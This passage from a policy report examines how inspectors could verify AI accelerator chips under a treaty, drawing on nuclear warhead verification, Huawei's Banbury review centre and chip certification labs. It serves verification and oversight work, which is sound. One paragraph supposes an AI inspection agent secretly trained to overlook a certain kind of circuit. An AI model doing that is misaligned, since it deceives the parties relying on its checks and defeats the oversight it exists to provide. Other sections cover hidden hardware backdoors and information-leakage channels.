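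Russia had made four plutonium sources for the tests. The staff measured a 3.5-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.07 and two 1-kilogram sources with ratios of 0.07 and 0.25. They also measured a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result every time. When staff opened a door, pressed the emergency button or cut the electricity, the machine shut down as designed.

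These results from Sarov are good evidence that the machine could tell clearly different samples apart when nobody was trying to cheat. The fourth source would have been a harder test, since its mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 were exactly at the limits, but Kondratov and colleagues describe no measurement of it. They also describe only one plutonium measurement in secure mode, on a source that was not secret. Staff had filled in a groove on its container so that the machine would treat it as secret.

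Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not share any weapon data with it. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a portable, battery-powered device with a germanium detector. The two countries designed it together, and each built one. The device shows a single green or red light and then deletes its data. Both copies worked in a June 2009 exercise that used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium in a mock weapon.

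A later version measured the ratio of the two plutonium isotopes. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a report by the two governments, describes tests on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012. The team then changed the device to make it more accurate and tested it on standard plutonium samples in 2014. The governments used the results to estimate how often the device would give a wrong answer in a laboratory, but their report doesn't include the rates. They still called the device a research tool and expected difficulties in using it on real inspections.

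A December 2010 exercise showed how conditions outside the machine can undermine an inspection. Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons site that stood in for a foreign one. The hosts would not explain how the weapon container was built and told the inspectors little about the building. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts would be able to fool a detector there, and they never arrived at a plan for using one. An information barrier for chips would be similarly open to deception if the developer could choose which chips went into it.

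Later trials used other equipment and materials. Kerr, Decman and colleagues (2017), in *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System*, describe a neutron-based barrier built for an American-British exercise in 2011 and tested again in 2013 and 2014. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the British-Norwegian method on used reactor fuel. But Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, conclude that after thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a barrier that a host would allow near its secrets and that inspectors would believe.

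### Who had the machine last

The host has to worry about a hidden transmitter if the inspectors build the machine, while the inspectors have to worry about a hidden switch that makes it report yes if the host builds it. Either side could settle its doubts by taking the machine apart in private, but the other would then have to wonder whether it had been tampered with. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron observe in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012) that both sides will typically want to be the last to have access.

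The host usually has the advantage. Shea writes that the host country would have to manufacture the instrument and certify that it could not be used to spy, and that gaining confidence in such an instrument is the IAEA's most challenging task. After a secret measurement, the host also has reason to keep the machine, in case some trace of the data remains. American and Chinese specialists have at least discussed the problem. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015), a set of slides for a joint meeting in Beijing, sets out both sides' requirements.

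Joint design removes some of the difficulty. If both sides write the specification, choose the components and read the program, neither has to accept a part it does not understand. Britain and Norway wrote their program twice, once in a high-level language and once in instructions close to the processor's own, to see which was easier to check. But even if the design is sound, the machine used in the inspection may not have been built to it.

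MacArthur and colleagues would add random selection. The host makes several identical copies of the jointly designed machine and checks each one. The inspectors choose one at random for the inspection and take at least one other home, where they can dismantle it. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares. Before the inspection, both sides test the chosen machine together.

Suppose the host makes ten copies of the machine, and the inspectors use one and take another home to dismantle. The host does best by rigging five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspectors use a rigged machine and dismantle an unrigged one. If the inspectors take three home, the host does best by rigging two. Its chance of cheating undetected then falls to 13%, and it has a 53% chance of being caught, assuming the inspectors recognise a rigged machine when they dismantle it.

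The odds hold only if nobody alters the chosen machine between selection and inspection. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that this is hard to guarantee for a large machine deep inside the host's territory. Random selection moves the difficult checks to the inspectors' laboratory, where they have more time, but someone still has to watch the machine left behind. Small modules make this easier because inspectors can take a few parts to the laboratory instead of a whole detector.

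Kütt and Glaser instead looked for hardware too simple and too old to be suspicious. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Its designers could not have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection that no one had yet imagined. Enthusiasts have since photographed the processor and reconstructed its complete circuit, so it is probably better understood than any other processor.

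The old computer was fast enough to record 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes. It sorted them by energy into 12 groups and compared the totals with a stored reference measurement, or template. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. In 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, the two sets of scores were far apart. The tests used weak laboratory sources rather than plutonium, and the computer needed two purpose-built cards whose parts inspectors would also have to check.

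Kütt and Glaser plan to examine 6502 processors with high-resolution X-rays and compare them with the known circuit. So to trust the machine completely, inspectors would first have to match a finished chip to its design, which is the same task they would want the machine to do in a chip inspection. The 6502, however, has only 4,237 transistors, and its design is public.

### A sealed machine for comparing chips

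For the 800-square-millimetre accelerator, the information barrier would have to enclose a small laboratory. Microscope images reveal the layout too, so the microscope must go behind the barrier with the computer, as the germanium detector did. Inspectors would choose chips at random and watch them enter the laboratory. The machine would strip and image each layer, compare the images with the developer's layout file, and show a green light if they matched. Both sides would then watch the storage drives and the remains of the chips being destroyed.

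The open mode would also work well for chips. Inspectors could take chips with a published design, secretly alter some of them, and check whether the machine detects the changes. During a secret comparison, the program could randomly change a few shapes in its own copy of the layout and confirm that it finds the differences.

A device that checks chip designs cannot be as simple as the warhead devices. Kütt and Glaser's comparison uses 12 numbers, while the accelerator has billions of shapes. If each pixel covers a square 5 nanometres wide, an image of one layer contains 32 trillion pixels. A 6502 processor reading 100,000 pixels a second would take ten years to finish. The work divides easily, so a thousand of these processors could do it in four days, but inspectors would then have to check a thousand circuit boards and the network between them.

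The realistic choice is a cluster of modern servers, but their processors have billions of transistors and raise the same doubts as the accelerator itself. Part of Kütt and Glaser's argument would still hold if the servers bought were made before treaty negotiations began, since nobody could have rigged them for this test. They could still contain a general-purpose backdoor. Baker and colleagues propose clusters whose security both sides can confirm, built to let a lot of information in and very little out.

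Even a trustworthy green light would not rule out a backdoor in the declared design. To check for one, the machine would also have to analyse the circuit, and the two sides would have to agree on what it should look for. They could choose a narrow question, such as whether anything outside the security block can reach the stop signal. But writing a program that recognises every possible backdoor is much harder than writing one that compares a plutonium ratio with 0.1.

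Baker and colleagues describe two ways to test secret material behind a barrier. The machine could run a fixed set of tests, or people or AI agents could run one test after another, choosing each based on the result of the last. They note that people would pose a greater risk to confidentiality. An AI agent could do what makes human inspectors valuable under managed access, such as following a wire that goes somewhere odd, and the parties could delete the agent afterwards. But the parties could read every byte of the model's billions of parameters, as Harack recommends, without learning whether someone had trained it to overlook a certain kind of circuit.

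### How much an answer gives away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Baker and colleagues use this to explain how a developer could allow tests it had not seen. A test that can output only "pass" or "fail" can reveal very little about the developer's secrets. The program could also forbid certain operations, such as reading out individual values. If the developer instead insisted on seeing the tests in advance, it could cheat on them more easily.

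Inspectors would usually like more than one bit. For the example chip, the possible outputs range from a single light to everything the machine has worked out:

| What the machine shows for one chip | Maximum information | What inspectors could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One light for the whole chip | 1 bit | Accept the chip or ask questions |
| The number of differences in each of 20 layers | About 600 bits | Judge whether they look like imaging errors |
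| One light for each square millimetre | 800 bits | See which part of the chip has a problem |
| Pictures of 100 suspicious spots, with a million grey pixels each | 800 million bits | Examine those spots themselves |
| The complete reconstructed circuit | About 800 billion bits, at 10 per transistor | Repeat the whole analysis, or copy the chip |

Repeated yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret measurement. Suppose inspectors could reset the AVNG's mass limit before each measurement of the same item. If they knew the item contained less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, they could set the limit at 4 kilograms, then at 2 or 6 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After ten measurements they would know the mass to within 8 grams. The two sides therefore have to fix the limits before the inspection.

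A machine that compares chips has to tolerate some errors. If it misread one shape in a million, an unaltered chip with 10 billion shapes would show 10,000 differences. But if the machine accepted any chip with up to 10,000 differences, it could miss a backdoor of a thousand transistors. The program would do better to ignore scattered differences and flag clusters.

Any tolerance also gives inspectors a way to extract secrets if they can choose what the machine compares. Suppose they are allowed to test the machine by changing its copy of the layout, which they can't see. They first introduce errors until one more difference would turn the light red. Then they draw a wire at some other spot. If the real chip has a wire there, the number of differences stays the same and the light stays green. If it doesn't, the light turns red. Either way, the inspectors learn whether the chip has a wire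 at that spot, and they can repeat the test at other spots.

At one bit per answer, copying the whole chip would take hundreds of billions of answers. But ten answers are enough to pick out one of about a thousand possible arrangements of the arithmetic units, which might be what a competitor wants to know. The number of bits limits how much information can leak, but not how valuable it is, so the machine should choose any test changes at random, and the agreement should limit the number of answers per design. Checking 59 chips with one light each would reveal at most 59 bits.

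The machine can also leak information through channels other than its answer, such as timing. If the light could come on at any second within an hour, a rigged program could encode almost 12 bits in the choice of second. The machine should therefore always answer at a fixed time.

Most of the pressure to reveal more would come after a red light. An honest chip might fail because of a speck of dust, and the developer would want to know why. For the plutonium device, Langner and colleagues considered a private display that would show error codes only to the host, with a one-way link to assure inspectors that the host was not tampering. A chip developer could likewise look at the suspicious spots privately and report that it had found dust, but the inspectors would have to trust that report.

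The two sides could return to managed access for those spots alone. Ten pictures, each of a square 10 micrometres wide, would show about a millionth of the chip's area. They would still contain about 100,000 transistors in each fully imaged set of layers, enough to reveal a thousand-transistor backdoor. The foundry would also have to agree to the pictures, because they would show its gate shapes, which appear almost everywhere on the chip.

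## Comparing a chip with a reference chip without recording either

An information barrier has to record a secret before it can hide it, so both sides need to trust the machine. Another approach is to make the measurement without ever recording the secret. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains the idea with marbles. A host wants to show an inspector that two bags hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and the inspector counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same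 number, but the inspector can't tell how many of the marbles came from the bags.

### Filling the detectors in advance

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, turns this idea into a test for nuclear weapons. The host wants to prove that a warhead due for dismantling is identical to a reference warhead. A beam of fast neutrons passes through each warhead and reaches a bank of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the detector counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's interior.

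The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. When a neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can expand into a bubble large enough to photograph. The bubbles stay in the gel, so they accumulate over several exposures. The tubes have no electronics to tamper with. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each tube to enough neutrons to make up for those the warhead will block. Together, the tubes hold the complement, or negative, of the expected picture. If the warhead is genuine, every tube should finish with the same total, which both sides agreed on beforehand.

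Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 bubbles, and a fake warhead has a lighter metal in its thick part:

| Bubbles in the tube | Behind a thick part | Behind a thin part |
|---|---|---|
| Preloaded by the host | 700 | 400 |
| Added through a genuine warhead | 300 | 600 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for the fake | 1,150 | 1,000 |

A count of random events typically varies by about its square root, which is 32 here, so chance would almost never produce a surplus of 150.

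The random variation also has to be the same in every tube, or inspectors could use it to learn the secret. Suppose the host could put exactly 700 bubbles in the first tube and exactly 400 in the second. Only the bubbles added during the inspection would then vary, so repeated totals would spread by about 17 in the first tube (the square root of 300) and about 24 in the second (the square root of 600). After 50 repetitions, inspectors could estimate each hidden count from the spread to within about 20%. An earlier version of the proposal, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), therefore requires the preload to vary at random too, as it does if the host makes it with a neutron source. Both totals then spread by about 32, just as they would with no warhead in the beam.

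A dishonest host could prepare one set of tubes to match the reference and another to match a fake. The host therefore has to present the tubes before the inspectors decide at random which set to use on which object. With one reference and one fake, the host has a 50% chance of getting the pairing it wants. Over five rounds with fresh tubes, its chance of going undetected falls to 1 in 32, if the test catches every mismatch. A wrong pairing exposes the cheating and reveals part of the picture the host was trying to hide, so the protocol protects the host's secrets only if the host follows it.

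### What the experiments found

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method without nuclear material. Their reference object was an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes, each about 5 centimetres wide, under an aluminium hood. They placed seven tubes in a row behind it and preloaded them to match. They then tested the same arrangement and four altered ones, repeating each test ten times to reach a combined total of 1,191 bubbles per tube.

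| Object under the hood | Chance that a genuine object would give readings at least this uneven |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube removed | Less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The test clearly detected the swap and the added or missing cubes. The aluminium cube was a borderline case, since a genuine object would look that uneven about once in 77 tests. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold or repeated testing for borderline results. When the objects matched, the readings scattered about as much as the researchers had predicted from random counting, so they showed no sign of the pattern under the hood. The experiment used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy.

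Philippe and colleagues also calculate the odds for larger groups. Suppose a host presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with nine sets of tubes made to match the fakes, and the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time. There is a 10% chance that the one honest set goes to the reference, in which case the host succeeds. Otherwise, the host succeeds only if the test misses the mismatch, which adds another 9%, for a total chance of 19%.

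Fast-neutron measurements can't always distinguish weapon material from a well-chosen substitute. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which each isotope absorbs high-energy photons at its own set of energies and then emits photons again. A beam passing through a warhead loses photons at those energies. It then hits a foil containing the same isotopes, and the more photons the warhead absorbed, the fewer the foil emits. The detectors measure only the photons from the foil. Because only the host knows what is in the foil, inspectors can't tell whether a weak signal means a lot of plutonium in the warhead or very little in the foil.

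The method assumes that the foil stays the same for both objects, which the two sides could ensure by keeping it in joint custody. Inspectors also have to measure the objects from several random directions to catch a fake with the right materials in the wrong shape. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) does not call the method zero-knowledge, because inspectors see the foil's full spectrum. An inspector might be able to work out the warhead's contents by combining the signals at several energies. The host can prevent this by adding plates of secret thickness to the beam, so that inspectors could learn only an upper limit on those contents.

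*Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting* (Murphy, 2016) describes a simulation in which two 21-second measurements caught a standard set of fakes more than 99.9% of the time. Vavrek and colleagues then built the system and tested it on sheets of depleted uranium between layers of plastic. Replacing all the uranium with lead changed the signal by 8 to 11 standard deviations, and replacing half of it changed the signal by 4.6. A repeat measurement of the genuine object differed by 1.7. Each object took about an hour to measure. Real warheads are much thicker and would need a stronger beam and more detectors.

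Marleau's (2025) final report on a measuring device called COGNIZANT describes how to avoid using the secret preload or foil. Two radioactive objects stand on opposite sides of one detector, which sits inside a rotating mask. One half of the mask is the inverse of the other, so wherever it lets radiation through from the first object, it blocks radiation from the second. If the objects match, the total count stays constant as the mask turns. Nothing inside the device is secret, so inspectors may examine it at any time. An early version correctly distinguished matching from non-matching arrangements of plutonium oxide. Marleau cautions that small fluctuations could still reveal design information if inspectors kept the data from many measurements.

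### What would carry over to chips

None of these experiments compared chips, and possibly nobody has tried to compare two chips without recording either. Engineers do look for hardware Trojans (hidden malicious changes to a circuit) by comparing a chip's power use or timing with that of a trusted reference chip, but they record both measurements. Warhead researchers try to avoid chips. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built their electronics from about 500 separate components because they consider it impossible, with current inspection techniques, to rule out undeclared logic in an integrated circuit, which is what chip inspectors would have to do.

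X-rays would be the closest equivalent to the neutron beam. A plate that adds up exposures could hold the negative of the reference chip's X-ray picture. With pixels 100 micrometres wide, the picture of the 800-square-millimetre accelerator would have 80,000 pixels, 400 of them covering the security block. If the factory had left the block out, that whole patch would probably fail to match the reference.

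A backdoor is much harder to find. The thousand-transistor circuit described earlier would cover about 10 square micrometres, and the die has room for 80 million pixels of that size. Suppose the backdoor changed the count in one pixel by 1%. Chance alone would put dozens of the pixels more than five standard deviations from the agreed total, so the alarm threshold would have to be about six standard deviations. For a 1% change to reach that threshold, each pixel would need about 360,000 counts. A strong X-ray source could supply them, but genuine chips would also have to match each other to well within 1% in every pixel.

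The chip and the plate would also have to line up to a fraction of a micrometre. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues warn in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review of the warhead method, that misalignment makes edges show up as too many counts on one side and too few on the other. On a chip, that would reveal the outlines of the circuit. They suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone reads their counts, so that inspectors learn that something differs but not where. Glass tubes would be easy to shuffle, but a plate with 80 million pixels would have to be taken apart.

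Inspectors could also run the same program on both chips and measure only the difference in their power draw, much as Marleau's mask compares two sources of radiation. However, genuine chips are not identical. Bellemare (2024) explains in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that tiny manufacturing variations give chips of the same design different physical properties, which engineers can use as a fingerprint for each chip. Manufacturers also commonly sell large chips with faulty units switched off, so two genuine accelerators may do the same work in different parts of the die.

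Suppose the accelerator draws 700 watts and genuine chips differ by 5%, or 35 watts. On average, a thousand of its 80 billion transistors would use about 9 microwatts, four million times less than that difference. The variation would also undermine secrecy. If one chip always draws 5% more than the other, the difference in their power draw is the secret power trace at one-twentieth of its size, and inspectors could amplify it. The host could adjust the equipment to cancel a uniform difference, but not one that depends on which part of the chip is in use.

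Measuring a smaller area would help. A probe that picks up electromagnetic emissions from a square 100 micrometres wide covers about a million transistors, so the backdoor would make up a thousandth of them. Timing tests can be even more specific, because a gate attached to a wire slows the signals on that wire regardless of what the rest of the chip is doing. But the inspectors would have to test the right wire, and the extra delay might be smaller than the normal variation between chips. Averaging measurements from many reference chips would give a better estimate of a typical chip, but the chip under test would still differ from that average because of its own variation.

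Electrical tests have little to detect while a backdoor is dormant. According to *ZTEE*, Flashbots' article on making chip supply chains trustworthy, ordinary testing and power analysis are likely to catch Trojans that are always active, but not those that wait for a secret trigger. Some Trojans change only the doping, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts. An X-ray comparison would probably miss these because every shape in the layout stays the same.

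Measuring a chip also usually reveals less secret information than measuring a warhead. Anyone who buys an accelerator can record its power draw, and a coarse X-ray picture shows little more than the die photographs that developers often publish. Secrecy would matter more for chips that a company uses only in its own data centres, or for pictures so sharp that a competitor would not need to delayer the chip. The comparison is therefore easiest at coarse resolutions, which reveal little that the developer needs to protect.

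### Where the reference chip comes from

A perfect comparison would still show only that two chips match. Marleau and colleagues point out that all the objects a host presents could match because they are all empty containers. They saw no way to do without a reference that inspectors trust for some other reason. When Princeton University (2016) announced the cube experiment, it listed obtaining and confirming the reference warhead among the unresolved questions.

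The usual proposal for choosing a reference warhead is to take one at random from a deployed missile. A state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent, so a deployed warhead is probably real. Inspectors could likewise take a reference chip from a busy data centre, but the company's reliance on that chip would show only that it computes properly, because a chip with a backdoor trains AI models just as well as one without.

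Random selection stops a developer from preparing one special chip for the inspectors. It also helps if only some chips lack the required feature. If 5% lacked it, inspectors would have a 5% chance of choosing one as the reference, but most of the other chips would then fail to match it. The inspectors would know there were two kinds of chip, but not which kind complied. Random selection doesn't protect against a backdoor in the design itself, because any chip chosen as the reference would contain it.

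Someone therefore has to establish what the reference chip contains. Delayering would destroy it, so inspectors would have to choose several chips at random, compare them with one another, keep one and take the rest apart. Their confidence in the chip they kept would depend on a comparison that might miss a difference of a thousand transistors. They would also need a trustworthy design to check the dismantled chips against, but the developer wants to keep that design secret.

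Once the two sides have accepted a reference, joint custody prevents either from swapping it. Marleau and colleagues note that the reference warhead must be present at every later comparison, and its history must still be beyond doubt. This would be easier with chips, since the two sides could keep dozens of sealed references in several countries. But joint custody does not remove any backdoor that was in the chip when they sealed it. Transistors also slow down with use, so a reference kept in a safe for years may no longer match genuine chips that have been running in a data centre. Each time a developer revised a chip to fix a fault, the two sides would need a new reference.

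## Inspectors trusted by both sides

A comparison with a reference chip is useful only if someone has established what the reference contains, which requires the design. The developer could show the whole design to a few engineers whom both sides accept. The engineers would study it for as long as necessary and report only their conclusions, such as whether the feature is present and whether anything else in the chip can defeat it.

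The reviewers see the whole design, which is the great advantage of this approach. There is no masked region where someone could hide a backdoor of a thousand transistors, and the reviewers can trace the example chip's stop signal all the way into the arithmetic units. They can read the hardware description, in which signals have names, and question the engineers who wrote it. Nobody has to build a trustworthy machine first. Perhaps ten people learn the secrets, and none of them works for the rival government.

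Reviewing an accelerator's hardware description would take a long time. If the description has 5 million lines and a careful reviewer gets through 200 an hour, the review would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 person-years. Ten reviewers would need a year and a half, and developers often replace their chips almost that quickly.

The size of the team also affects the risk of a leak. If each person had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the design in a year of work, those 15 person-years would carry a risk of about 1.5%. Forty people working for ten years would carry a risk of about 33%. These figures are too low because the reviewers could also leak what they remember after the work ends.

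### Who could do it

Baker and colleagues compare inspectors from a rival state with those from a third party. A host may find it easier to trust a third party to act in good faith and not steal information or tamper with equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up, and it may be less effective because it lacks a major state's intelligence services. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Letting an international agency do its own spying would create new risks for every state it inspected.

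A tip from an intelligence agency that a backdoor is in the memory controller might let reviewers search 20 square millimetres of a chip instead of 800. However, inspectors who depend on such tips can come to look like spies. The United Nations commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on national intelligence agencies. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. The UN replaced the commission that year with a body whose inspectors were all on the UN payroll.

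A permanent international secretariat could give reviewers a career, legal immunity and secrecy rules like those of the OPCW. Its main difficulty would be recruiting engineers who understand the newest chips, because most of them work for the developers and their competitors. An engineer who joined for three years would probably go back to one of those companies.

Baker and colleagues also suggest an intermediate option, in which a state's own verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The office could hire them to review chip designs too. It would keep its access to national intelligence, and the host would deal with reviewers who have less reason to serve the rival state. But coming from a neutral country doesn't guarantee independence. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which trusted it partly because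 Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 journalists revealed that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened its machines.

For the most sensitive reviews, Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating human inspectors who volunteer for it, an idea they take from Harack and colleagues. China isolates the people who write its university entrance exam in a guarded place until students have taken it. This works because the questions only need to stay secret until a known day. A chip design stays valuable for years, and few engineers would volunteer to be isolated that long. A shorter isolation would still stop reviewers from passing on files or taking instructions during the review, but they could reveal what they remembered afterwards.

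### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain has the most relevant experience of showing a company's secrets to a small trusted group. In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Its staff examine the source code and hardware of Huawei equipment in British networks. The centre belongs to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei indirectly owns, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Huawei also pays for the centre, according to Capacity Media's *Try harder disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. The stated reason for this arrangement, quoted by Verdict, was to protect Huawei's intellectual property.

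The British government vets the centre's staff, who numbered 39 at the end of 2020. All of them need the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. Vetting typically takes six months, during which colleagues escort the new recruits. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that three recruits had failed vetting and left the centre.

A parliamentary committee thought vetting the staff was not enough. According to the Taipei Times (2016), it concluded that the company was "effectively policing themselves" because the staff were Huawei employees. The committee wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to staff the centre. Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"* reported that, at a minimum, the committee wanted GCHQ to audit the work and the government to help choose the staff.

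The government let Huawei keep the centre but set up the Oversight Board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. The other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could hire, spend and report without interference from Huawei's headquarters, but it did not judge the quality of the technical work.

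A review of 2020 found that six of nine requests for Huawei hardware had arrived late. A letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff had also lapsed in December before Huawei renewed it. The HCSEC Oversight Board still concluded that the safeguards had worked. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine, and it insisted that the NCSC be free to choose.

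The centre was good at finding flaws. In 2018 it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, the HCSEC Oversight Board wrote in 2019. These included default passwords and memory errors in code that anyone on the network could reach. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state was responsible. But a treaty inspector can find that distinction hard to draw, because a deliberate backdoor can look exactly like a careless mistake.

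### Which code was in the network?

The reviewers in Banbury read source code, but the equipment runs binaries, which are machine instructions compiled from source code. If Huawei had built its binaries from different code, the reviewers would have learned nothing about the equipment in use. The centre therefore wanted to build each product itself and check that the result was equivalent to what Huawei shipped.

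The first obstacle was that Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only part of each product's source code. Huawei agreed to deliver everything again by December 2017 and finished three months early. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, all the new packages contained more code than the old ones. The analysts at Banbury, who were among the world's best in telecoms security, had therefore been reviewing incomplete code for years.

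The second obstacle was that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own binaries. Some of its build tools gave different results each time, and the centre could not easily recreate many of Huawei's build environments. Huawei also kept poor track of which versions of its components went into each product. The two sides chose four products for a trial and, after much work, could build one of them repeatably. However, no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions not in use in Britain.

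The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in 2019 that it could offer only limited assurance. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied eight product builds whose code the NCSC could link to the deployed version. It promised to do the same for all the network products it officially released and sold in Britain from that December. The board had warned that even a perfect match does not show the code is well written or secure.

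Reviewers of a chip would face the same gap between the description they read and the chips that leave the factory, but they would have fewer versions to review. Huawei could change its software with every update, whereas a chip developer needs new masks to change a circuit. One person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about such a change, and that it would leave a paper trail with several layers of approval. Reviewers could ask for that paper trail, although a government determined to cheat could forge it.

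American sanctions did more damage to the centre than any dispute between Huawei and Britain. The United States put Huawei's British company on a trade blacklist in May 2019, which made the centre less productive. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company that was not on the list. By then the United States had also restricted Huawei's access to chips. The NCSC doubted it could still provide enough assurance about some products, so it had advised operators to stop buying them. The British government had decided in July 2020 that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027.

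The board has published no annual report since 2021. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports a claim that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to withhold the next one, although work in Banbury continued. The government has since replaced the oversight committee with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

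Huawei's code-review centre in Banbury is encouraging evidence that inspectors can keep secrets. About 40 people worked with the company's code for years, and no leak from the centre appears to have become public. The centre is weaker evidence that two rival states could agree on the same inspectors, because Britain vetted the staff, Huawei employed them, and China's government had no formal role. Huawei also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since it wanted to keep selling to British operators. A treaty would have to protect its inspectors from its members' sanctions and export controls, or a trade dispute could stop the inspections.

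### Accredited laboratories

Chip companies already show their designs to outsiders when they want a security certificate. The main scheme for the chips in bank cards and passports is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The developer writes a document stating what the product protects and against what kind of attack. It then hires a laboratory approved by a national certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

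Common Criteria has seven assurance levels. From level 4 upwards, the developer must give the laboratory access to the implementation, which for a chip can mean the hardware description or the layout. Laboratories usually evaluate smart-card chips at level 4 or higher, with extra requirements. Evaluators visit the chip's design and manufacturing sites. They also attack sample chips with lasers, fine probes and measurements of power consumption. Their detailed report stays confidential, and the certification body publishes a short summary.

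The scheme can also protect secrets that belong to several companies. A bank card typically combines one company's chip with another company's software. After evaluating the chip, a laboratory writes a shortened report for whoever evaluates the software, so the software company and its laboratory never need the full chip design. Similarly, a laboratory that Arm trusts could examine a licensed processor core once, and the accelerator's reviewers could rely on its report. They would have to check separately for a backdoor split between the core and the rest of the chip, since each half might look harmless on its own.

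FIPS 140-3 is the American standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store keys and encrypt data. The developer again chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. The developer gives the laboratory source code for software, schematics or hardware descriptions for circuits, and a model of the states the module can be in. The laboratory checks these against the standard and tests whether the module encrypts correctly. American and Canadian officials then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate.

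Neither kind of certificate shows that a product has no backdoor. An evaluation covers only the part of the product that the developer includes in its scope, so a decoy security block could earn an excellent certificate. The schemes are also designed mainly to test whether a product resists outsiders. The laboratory expects the developer to want a secure product, which a treaty inspector cannot assume.

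Evaluators miss flaws even when the developer is honest. In 2017 researchers found that certified chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years, and Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. In 2024 the security researcher Thomas Roche reported another flaw in Infineon's chips, which let an attacker with physical access and expensive equipment extract a secret key. Evaluators had missed it for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Both flaws were accidental, whereas a state that planted a backdoor would try to hide it from the evaluators.

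The standard that inspectors check against can itself be flawed. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers soon showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency had done this, and NIST dropped the generator the next year. Until then, a laboratory could approve a product containing the suspected backdoor because the product followed the standard.

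Governments place limited trust in one another's laboratories. Around 30 countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, but generally only if the product was evaluated at level 2 or below, which requires no source code or layout, or was tested against jointly agreed requirements. A group of European countries accepts higher levels for smart cards. China belongs to neither arrangement. An AI treaty would therefore have to build the trust it needed. It should also change who pays the laboratories, because one that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to favour that developer. The parties could instead pay laboratories from a common fund and assign them at random from a list both sides had approved.

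### Software in place of a trusted person

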